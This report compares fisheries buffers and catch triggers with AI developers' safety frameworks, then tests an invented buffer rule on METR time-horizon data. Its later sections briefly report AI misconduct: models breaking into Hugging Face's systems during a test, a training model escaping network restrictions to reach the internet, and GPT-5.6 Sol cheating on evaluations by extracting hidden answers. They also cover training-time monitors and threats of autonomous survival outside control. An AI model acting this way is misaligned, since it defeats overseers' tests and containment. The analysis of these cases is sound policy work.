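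ICES did roughly this for mackerel in 2025. It based its forecast only on the low recruitment of 2017 to 2025, which reduced the advised catch, but it didn't lower the limit to match. The European Commission proposed a 15 per cent cut in the catch of sole in the Bay of Biscay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*. The standard rule of fishing at the maximum-yield rate would have meant a 9 per cent cut, but scientists doubted that this would let the stock recover.

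### Mackerel, and quotas that add up to too much

Scientists had a buffer for north-east Atlantic mackerel, but governments let their fleets fish through it. The stock grew from the 2000s until 2014 and spread north and west on its summer feeding migrations, according to the Thünen Institute's *Erläuterung des ICES Advice für 2026*. Countries that had caught little mackerel now had it in their own waters. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,263 tonnes in 2011.

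Since then, the governments that share the stock have been unable to agree on how to divide it. Each has set its own quota, and the quotas add up to more than the advised catch. The figures below come from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025).

| Year | Advised catch, tonnes | Sum of national quotas | Actual catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
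| 2017 | 857,185 | 1,173,000 | 1,161,226 | 35% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 864,000 | 838,441 | 9% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (expected) | 31% |

Boats mostly stayed close to the quotas, so the excess came from the quotas governments set rather than from poor enforcement. The change from 2017 to 2018 also suggests that if ICES lowered its advice to allow for overfishing, catches would fall by less than the advice. ICES cut its advice by 36 per cent, but the catch fell by only 12 per cent.

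The buffer gave little warning either. In ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024), the stock was above its trigger, its precautionary point and its limit. A year later, ICES put it at 2.74 million tonnes, below all three. The limit was 3.07 million tonnes and the precautionary point, which was also the trigger, was 4.12 million, so the buffer was about 1.05 million tonnes wide. The stock had shrunk, but ICES had also adopted a new assessment model and recalculated the reference points. PelAC's *Pelagic Advisory Council Advice on the Benchmark report on Northeast Atlantic Mackerel* (2025) lists among the old model's problems past revisions of up to 2 million tonnes, nearly twice the width of the buffer.

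By then, advice could do little in the short run. Even with no fishing in 2026, ICES calculated a 39 per cent chance that the stock would still be below its limit in 2027. If boats repeated their 2025 catch, the chance was 79 per cent. ICES advised 174,357 tonnes, 70 per cent less than the year before, which gave the stock an even chance of recovering to the limit.

WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports that the EU asked the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters, to follow this advice, and that most refused. In December 2025, Norway, the UK, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total catch of 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above the advice. According to the UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), they gave themselves 79.45 per cent of this total,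 leaving about a fifth for the EU, Greenland and Russia, which had not signed.

The higher figure did have some scientific basis, since it is the catch that ICES's ramp gives for a stock of that size. ICES advised less because, with that catch, the stock was forecast to be 2.96 million tonnes in 2027, about 3 per cent below the limit. More than 40 per cent of that forecast was young fish whose numbers ICES had assumed rather than estimated, so assuming slightly more of them would have made 299,010 tonnes the official advice. PelAC (2026) complained that two ICES groups had made conflicting recommendations, and traced this to ICES's new guidelines for stocks below their limit. The larger catch raised the calculated chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027 from 50 to 57 per cent.

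*Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that ICES now estimates the stock at 3.2 million tonnes and advises a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, 102 per cent more than it advised for 2026. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes the same advice as an 11 per cent cut. The two figures can both be correct if the cut is measured against the catch expected in 2026. That catch would then be nearly 400,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised.

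Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, told Strong that the improvement vindicates the governments' decision on the 2026 catch. But in 2025 ICES forecast a 2026 stock of between 2.6 and 2.8 million tonnes whether boats caught nothing or 940,000 tonnes, so smaller catches can't explain an estimate of 3.2 million. Better recruitment or another revision of the assessment is a more likely explanation. If the 2025 limit and its sigma still apply, a stock estimated at 3.2 million tonnes has about a 41 per cent chance of being below the limit.

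Governments have tried several remedies. Fishnews reports that all six coastal states agreed to follow the advice for 2027 but did not agree on how to share the catch, which was the original problem. According to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*, NEAFC adopted the same total by majority vote, with Russia voting against. NEAFC reserved 1,765 tonnes for Russia, whose boats had caught 84,526 tonnes in 2024, and set penalties for taking more. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and Iceland backed an earlier limit by closing their ports to Russian vessels carrying too much mackerel.

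Buyers have applied pressure too. The Marine Stewardship Council says the mackerel, herring and blue whiting fisheries lost their sustainability certificates because of the quota disputes, and that over ten years boats caught 7.2 million tonnes more of these fish than scientists advised.

The four governments also asked ICES for simulations that would improve the buffer itself, with catches consistently 10, 20 and 30 per cent above the advice and triggers from 3 to 6 million tonnes. A rule that passes the 5 per cent test only when everybody obeys it would fail in these simulations, so managers would know about the problem in advance. However, even 30 per cent is below the average excess since 2010.

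### Is European quota-setting to blame?

Many governments outside the EU share the mackerel fishery, but only EU countries fish in the western Baltic, where scientists also have extensive data on the few commercial species. Froese, Steiner and colleagues (2025) chose this sea for *Systemic failure of European fisheries management*, and argue that the EU still failed to carry out key objectives of its own fisheries law there, and that overfishing and collapses continue.

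*Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), published by GEOMAR, the research centre where several of the researchers work, describes the proposed remedy as setting quotas independently of national interests. A new body of scientists would set catch limits that ministers could not raise. Froese said the body would need to be as independent as a central bank (quoted in idw, 2025).

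The Thünen Institute, a German research institute that takes part in the criticized advisory system, replied in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed*. It called the article an opinion piece built on selected examples and asked whether researchers independent of politics could really take over such decisions. The point about selection is fair, because a few stocks in one small sea are enough to show that the system can fail without any outside country's involvement, but not how often it does.

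An independent body could stop ministers from raising a quota above the advice, as the 2006 law does in the United States, but it would not address the other problems. An EU body could not bind Norway or Russia, and quotas that follow the advice can still be too high if the estimates behind them are wrong. The US law applied in New England for part of the period that Wiedenmann and Jensen studied, and boats there mostly stayed within their targets, but overfishing continued because of such errors.

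### One net, several stocks

Managers calculate a buffer for each stock separately, but a net can catch several stocks at once. If boats catch a healthy stock and a depleted one together, taking a safe amount of the first can mean taking too much of the second.

Suppose boats in the bay take 2 tonnes of a rare ray with every 100 tonnes of flatfish, and the ray can withstand a catch of 100 tonnes a year. Catching the full flatfish limit of 16,000 tonnes would kill 320 tonnes of ray. To protect the ray, managers would have to stop the flatfish fishery at 5,000 tonnes, a 69 per cent cut, even though the flatfish are in no danger. If they lower only the ray's catch limit, boats may throw the extra rays overboard dead.

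Managers face this choice with horse mackerel. ICES advised a catch of up to 74,214 tonnes from the western stock in 2026, but zero from the North Sea stock that boats catch with it. Further south, three horse mackerel species share a single quota. ICES warns that this prevents managers from effectively controlling the fishing rate on each species and could lead to overfishing of any of them. A buffer on the combined quota doesn't help much, because boats can take most of the quota from the weakest species.

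One common remedy is to leave room for accidental catches. ICES advised no catch of western horse mackerel in 2023 and 2024. Norway still set a quota of 5,000 tonnes in each year and reserved 2,000 tonnes of it for horse mackerel that ocean-going boats caught while fishing for other species, according to the Norwegian fisheries directorate's *Regulering av fisket etter hestmakrell i 2026*. This keeps the other fisheries open and the accidental catch on record. It also means the real catch was never zero, so a forecast of recovery that assumed no fishing would be too optimistic.

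The alternative is to catch the species separately, by using nets that let some fish escape or closing areas where the weak stock gathers. Unlike a lower quota, these measures change which fish the boats catch.

### When the limit moves

Canada closed its commercial fishery for northern cod in 1992, after the stock collapsed. For years, its scientists set the biomass limit at the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, and the stock remained well below it. In 2023, they extended the assessment back to the 1950s and adopted a lower limit. The stock moved from Canada's "critical" zone to its "cautious" zone, and in June 2024 the government reopened the commercial fishery with a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes.

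The scientific case for the change was that a limit should mark the stock size at which recruitment suffers. The 1980s average was a stand-in based on a short record, and a longer record suggested that recruitment held up at smaller stock sizes. Critics, including the conservation group Oceana Canada, objected that the stock had hardly grown for several years and had changed category because the limit was lowered.

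Both sides can be right, because a limit based on more data is probably more accurate, but a fishery that reopens right after a revision has no more fish than when it was closed. The revision also deserves more scrutiny because the reopening depended on it. Scientists had a longer record to justify the new limit, but an error in it would harm this stock more than the same error in the old limit, which kept the fishery closed.

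A new assessment model can raise or lower a stock's limit. The new mackerel model raised both the estimated stock and the limit, and the stock ended up below the limit. When a new model moved western horse mackerel out of danger, ICES also lowered that stock's limit and precautionary point, mainly because the new assessments were more consistent from year to year, according to Fiskeridirektoratet (2025). The advised catch rose from zero to about 75,000 tonnes.

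ICES warns readers of its mackerel advice to compare the current reference points only with the latest assessment. This prevents false alarms but makes it hard to check whether a stock has really recovered. Managers could run the old and new models side by side for a few years and report the stock's status under each.

### Where a larger buffer would have helped

New England is the best place to test a larger buffer, because Wiedenmann and Jensen give an average error for each stock. If managers aimed for exactly 75 per cent of the maximum rate, then boats on average fished eight of the 14 stocks above the maximum. If managers had doubled the buffer by aiming for 50 per cent, and fishing had fallen in proportion, white hake and Georges Bank winter flounder would have been fished below the maximum and Georges Bank cod only slightly above it. To keep the other five below the maximum, including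 Gulf of Maine cod and all three yellowtail flounder stocks, managers would have had to aim for between 19 and 28 per cent. A buffer that size is close to closing the fishery, and applying it to every stock would have meant losing a lot of catch from healthy ones such as redfish and pollock.

A larger buffer also helps when productivity declines slowly. In the bay with halved growth, a constant rate of 0.12 would keep the stock at 80,000 tonnes, twice as much as a rate of 0.16 would. Managers would have time to notice the change before the stock reached its limit.

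A larger buffer would have made little difference to the snow crab, which died of heat and probably hunger. For mackerel, a higher trigger might have brought an earlier warning, but governments that ignored the advised catch had no obvious reason to follow a lower one. In mixed fisheries, the cut needed to protect the weakest stock depends on which stocks are caught together, and sigma, the uncertainty estimate used to set the buffer, does not account for that.

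Northern cod is a different case because its buffer is calculated from the limit. If scientists halve the limit, a precautionary point set at 1.4 times the limit also halves, and so does the gap in tonnes between the two points.

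## Margins and triggers in current AI safety frameworks

Companies that build the most advanced AI models also set limits, but define them by what a model can do. One limit is the point at which a model could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. The companies test each new model and judge whether it has reached a limit. If it has, their rules call for stronger safeguards or a halt. The companies mostly write these rules themselves and can change them.

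The best-known AI safety frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). In the EU, companies can also sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the European Commission. The table compares the four in fisheries terms.

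| Rules | Limit | Earlier line | Size of the gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Risk tiers that each company defines | A safety margin | Left to the company | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability | Test scores that prompt a review; being unable to rule out the limit | No published figure | Safeguards before release at High; a halt at Critical until safeguards are specified |
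| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | Early-warning tests | Meant to cover growth between tests; no published figure | More testing and faster work on safeguards |
| Anthropic | Capability levels; since February 2026, mainly a judgement of overall risk | A buffer in its first version | Meant to cover growth between tests | Formerly stronger safeguards or a pause; now regular risk reports |

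### The EU Code's safety margin

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that signs the Code must set criteria for which risks it will accept and use them to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model. The criteria are normally based on tiers of risk, which must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities.

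Each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must choose in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. Fisheries managers agree control rules beforehand for the same reason. But the Code sets no ceiling on the risk a company can accept, whereas a US fishery council can't accept more than a 50 per cent chance of overfishing.

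The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for gains in a model's capabilities after the company assesses it, abilities the assessment may have missed, and safeguard failures. To judge how much an assessment may have missed, a company can look at how accurate similar assessments were in the past, much as ICES's 2008 study group proposed for stock estimates.

Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes this as a duty to "quantify the safety margin". That may be too strong, because the Code calls only for an appropriate margin and gives no formula, minimum size or acceptable probability.

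OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Code and a Californian law, commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

### OpenAI's limits and its test scores

OpenAI's main rules are still in its Preparedness Framework. They cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two limits, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

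OpenAI's High threshold comes before Critical, but a model that reaches High is already dangerous, so the threshold is more than an early warning. The exception is AI research, where OpenAI treats High partly as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will require.

The nearest thing to a fishery trigger is what OpenAI calls an indicative threshold, a test score chosen beforehand to show that a model may have reached a limit. A fishery trigger starts a cut in fishing, but passing an indicative threshold only starts a review of the evidence by an internal group of senior staff. The group can decide that the model has crossed the limit or ask for more research, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

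The biology tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model OpenAI released in September 2026, show how the company sets these scores. On 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, 36 experts averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI set the threshold at 31 per cent, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score, and Astra scored 56 per cent. On a test of errors in laboratory instructions, the threshold was 54 per cent and Astra scored 41 per cent. Astra scored above three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI decided it should be "precautionarily treated as High".

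OpenAI also corrects for one known bias. Astra refuses some dangerous questions that it could answer, so OpenAI recalculates the score with refusals counted as correct. This raised the two results to 63 and 45 per cent. The second is still below the 54 per cent threshold. On a test of 108 questions, a model that matched the experts would score that low only about 4 per cent of the time.

That calculation accounts only for chance variation in which questions are on the test. It doesn't show how a score of 54 per cent relates to the limit, the point at which the model could help a beginner make a weapon. The threshold might be well below the dangerous level or above it. Similarly, the bay's managers could set an alarm for a certain number of fish in a survey net without knowing what stock size that number represents.

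### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to having two separate lines. In the 2024 version, the company planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months of further training. The early-warning tests were meant to leave an adequate "safety buffer" before a model reached a critical capability level.

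The buffer was mainly meant to cover how much a model could improve between tests, whereas an ICES buffer covers error in the estimate. AI developers need both, since a test can understate a model's current abilities and the model can then improve before the next test.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is set below the critical level. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Like the response to a fishery trigger, these steps came before the limit was reached and were milder than the response at the limit would be.

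The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, included a similar buffer. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to design tests that would give warning before a model reached the next level. In May 2025, it also released Claude Opus 4 with its next level of safeguards as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

### The Astra case

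AI models can improve much faster than a fish stock can shrink. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and another OpenAI model scored 76 per cent three months later. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

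The Critical level is much harder to reach. A model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In early August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It announced this conclusion on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

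OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. It also restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitored the model whenever it acted as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

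OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the designation and a July incident as reasons for the slowdown. During a cybersecurity test that month, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is therefore hard to tell how much the designation alone would have delayed Astra.

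On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on a test of attacks using known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

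OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level, and limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Under its framework, OpenAI should stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August it paused only the work that failed its new controls. It could argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the new controls supplied the missing standard. But in that case OpenAI wrote part of its response after the warning came, while the UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to decide in advance what they will do.

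In 2025, OpenAI said it would probably update the framework before any model reached Critical. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, two weeks before the designation.

### "Cannot rule out" as a precautionary point

A "cannot rule out" trigger works partly like a precautionary point. OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was past the limit, so uncertainty led it to take precautions instead of delaying them. Like a fishery buffer, the trigger can also prompt earlier action when the evidence is weaker. If a developer's tests are too easy to show what a strong model can't do, the developer will have to act sooner because it can't rule out danger. Better tests could let it continue safely for longer.

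The main difference is that OpenAI gives no probability. Under the ICES formula, a stock at the precautionary point has a 5 per cent chance of being past the limit. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" could mean 5 per cent, 40 per cent or, taken literally, almost any chance above zero, so two evaluators who agreed on the evidence could still disagree about whether it applied. To turn the phrase into a numerical buffer, OpenAI would need to choose an acceptable probability and estimate the error in its tests.

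*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, makes a related objection about safeguards. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't say how sure it must be that they work. The commentary therefore concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra case partly supports this. OpenAI did slow down, somewhat to its own disadvantage, but outsiders had no agreed figure they could use to check its decision to resume.

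A precautionary point also gives managers warning as a stock shrinks towards its limit. But Astra may already have been past the Critical limit on 7 August, since OpenAI attributed the change in its assessment to more evidence and further tests. The early designation helped because OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it was sure, though the model may already have been dangerous by then.

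The designation also becomes less informative if companies apply it to nearly every new model, just as a precautionary reference point does when it is set close to a stock's normal size.

OpenAI's monitoring of models during training has a more precise trigger. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The response, the deadline and what to do in case of doubt are all fixed in advance. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so OpenAI gives up a measurable amount of computing power for caution, much as a fishery gives up some of its catch.

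On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any major training run of this kind before continuing it.

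OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and one before its release. OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These checks depend partly on how a model behaves, so it could fail them without reaching a new capability limit.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

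Anthropic once had the clearest agreed response. Its earlier policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, matched each capability level with safeguards meant to keep the risk acceptable. If a model's abilities outpaced those safeguards, Anthropic would pause its development.

Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's main reason, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), was that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

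Uncertainty about the limits was another reason Anthropic removed the fixed response. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Fisheries scientists often can't find a clear limit either, but they usually choose a provisional one and keep the rule that applies when a stock reaches it.

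Anthropic has replaced its hard safety pledge with published safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The July 2026 version of the policy also provides for outside reviews. The policy now resembles a stock assessment without a control rule, because the reports may reveal a danger but don't commit the company in advance to a particular response.

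In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He also complained that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, but he credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

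Anthropic can still choose to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but told reporters the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A voluntary delay may reduce risk as much as a required one, but outsiders can't predict when the next one will happen.

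The argument against pausing alone also applied in the mackerel dispute, where a government that cut its own quota could expect others to keep fishing. It is a good reason to seek a joint agreement, but a weaker reason to reject every unilateral pause. OpenAI slowed Astra without a promise from its rivals and still released it within a month. That shows only that a company can manage a short pause. A year-long pause could set it back much further.

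### Common rules for competitors

OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

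In late 2026, OpenAI proposed common rules for AI developers. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a system in which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed each of several capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

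A shared measure would make it easier to set a limit and a buffer in the same units. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

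## A buffer rule for AI risk, worked through and tested

Nobody appears to have proposed a fisheries-style buffer for AI. The rule below was invented for this report from the ICES and US formulas, to test which of their assumptions still hold when the danger is an AI's abilities instead of a shortage of fish.

Some AI proposals come close to a buffer rule. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes a "yellow line" of early warning ahead of a "red line" of extreme risk, with stricter testing and safeguards for any model past the yellow line. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests giving a model easier versions of a dangerous task. If the model can do only an easy version, the margin of safety is the difference in difficulty between that version and the dangerous task. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) combines capability tests, thresholds and safeguards planned in advance. The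 fishery formulas would add a way to calculate how wide the gap between the yellow and red lines should be.

### The parts of the rule

This example applies the rule to the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time people needed. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length, measured by the time people needed, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

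| Part | In a fishery | In the AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Stock assessment | Time horizon |
| Limit | Blim or Flim | 100 hours (an invented figure) |
| Sigma | Disagreement between assessments of the same stock | Disagreement between evaluations of the same model |
| Accepted probability | 5% at ICES, up to 45% or more in the US | Chosen by a public body that has to answer for it |
| Precautionary point | Bpa or Fpa | A shorter horizon, calculated from the three rows above |
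| Response | Control rule | Steps that developers agree to beforehand |

A longer horizon is more dangerous, so the formula is the one ICES used for fishing rates. With a 5 per cent accepted probability, it is

precautionary point = limit × exp(−1.645 × sigma)

Boats can catch a little less each year, but a developer can't easily make a model a little less capable. The response therefore has to work in steps, and it has to start early because safeguards take time to build. Suppose they take six months and horizons double every four months. Horizons then grow by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 4), or 2.8, during that time, so the developer must start work when the horizon reaches the precautionary point divided by 2.8. This gives three steps.

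1. Below the starting line, the developer carries on as normal and has its models tested at agreed intervals.
2. From the starting line, the developer builds the safeguards that a model at the limit would need, and outside evaluators repeat the measurement.
3. From the precautionary point, the developer stops further training and wider release until the safeguards work.

### GPT-5.6 Sol under the rule

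In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
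|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and it regarded any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it was using.

A plain limit of 100 hours, with no buffer, would let the model through on either of the two lower readings. To add a buffer, one needs sigma. A 95 per cent interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the interval around 11.3 hours gives

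sigma = ln(40 ÷ 5) ÷ 3.92 = 0.53

and the precautionary point is 100 × exp(−1.645 × 0.53), or 42 hours. The starting line is 15 hours. A reading of 11.3 hours is below both, so the developer can carry on as normal.

But that interval leaves out uncertainty about how to score cheating, just as the margin of error from a single stock assessment leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure. Treating the three readings as three assessments of one stock, as Ralston and colleagues did with west-coast fish, gives a sigma of at least 1.6, since 270 hours is only a minimum. With a sigma of 1.6, the precautionary point falls to 7 hours, and 11.3 hours exceeds it.

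| Source of sigma | Sigma | Precautionary point | Starting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval around 11.3 hours | 0.53 | 42 hours | 15 hours |
| Upper half of that interval | 0.65 | 34 hours | 12 hours |
| Spread of the three readings | 1.6 | 7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Interval around 71 hours | 1.7 | 6 hours | 2 hours |

METR scored the same attempts in three ways, two of them opposite extremes. The three readings are therefore not a random sample, and their spread mostly shows how much the result depends on how cheating attempts are scored. Even with three random readings, sigma could be anywhere between about 0.8 and 10. However, the interval around 71 hours gives almost the same sigma without using the other two readings. That interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks.

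A regulator could remove this part of the disagreement by fixing the scoring rule in advance. Counting cheating as failure would give the developer the smaller sigma, but the evaluators still wouldn't know whether the model could have done those tasks honestly.

The problem is new. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon at least 24-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model that METR tested in November 2025. The ordinary interval was also wider for the newer model, with a sigma of 0.53 rather than 0.39. West-coast fisheries scientists increase sigma as an assessment ages, and an AI rule might need to increase it as models become too capable for the tests.

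The result also depends on the doubling time. If horizons doubled every three months, the starting line with the smaller sigma would be about 10 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be past it on every reading. Forecasts of AI progress can be badly wrong. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example involving tasks that a model must do without writing out its reasoning. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 put the horizon for such tasks at 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes.

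### METR's forecast and Anthropic's line

METR made a similar calculation in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to assess whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by surviving on their own outside human control. It resampled its data many times to get a range of possible time horizons and growth rates, and projected each one forward. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for catastrophe by either route.

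METR's method allows for measurement error, growth and delay, and it leaves an explicit 2.5 per cent chance of a higher result. It lacks an exact limit and an agreed response. The scoring again determines whether the forecast held. Two months after the forecast's date, GPT-5.6 Sol's result was 11.3 hours under one scoring method, which is below the projected maximum, and 71 hours under another, which is far above it.

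Anthropic has a threshold that can be tested in a similar way. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that the company reaches it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, the company reported that it hadn't reached the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report expressed less certainty. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

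In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the line. METR also spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that benchmark scores had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

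That interval gives a sigma of 0.16, so accepting a 5 per cent chance of being over the line puts the precautionary point at 1.54. If the August indicator had the same error, a reading of 1.97 meant a 46 per cent chance of being over the line, and Anthropic's public statement that it was "not yet" there had only a 54 per cent chance of being right. Even accepting a 40 per cent chance would have put the precautionary point at 1.92. Under either buffer, the company would have had to treat the line as reached, without first settling whether the true value was above or below two.

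METR already calls this line an early-warning threshold, but it still needs a warning in front of it because the safeguards are due when Anthropic reaches the line, and work on them has to start earlier. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces published estimates of the speed-up from at least 1.5, to about 1.7, to 1.9. The earliest estimate was only six weeks old when METR reported.

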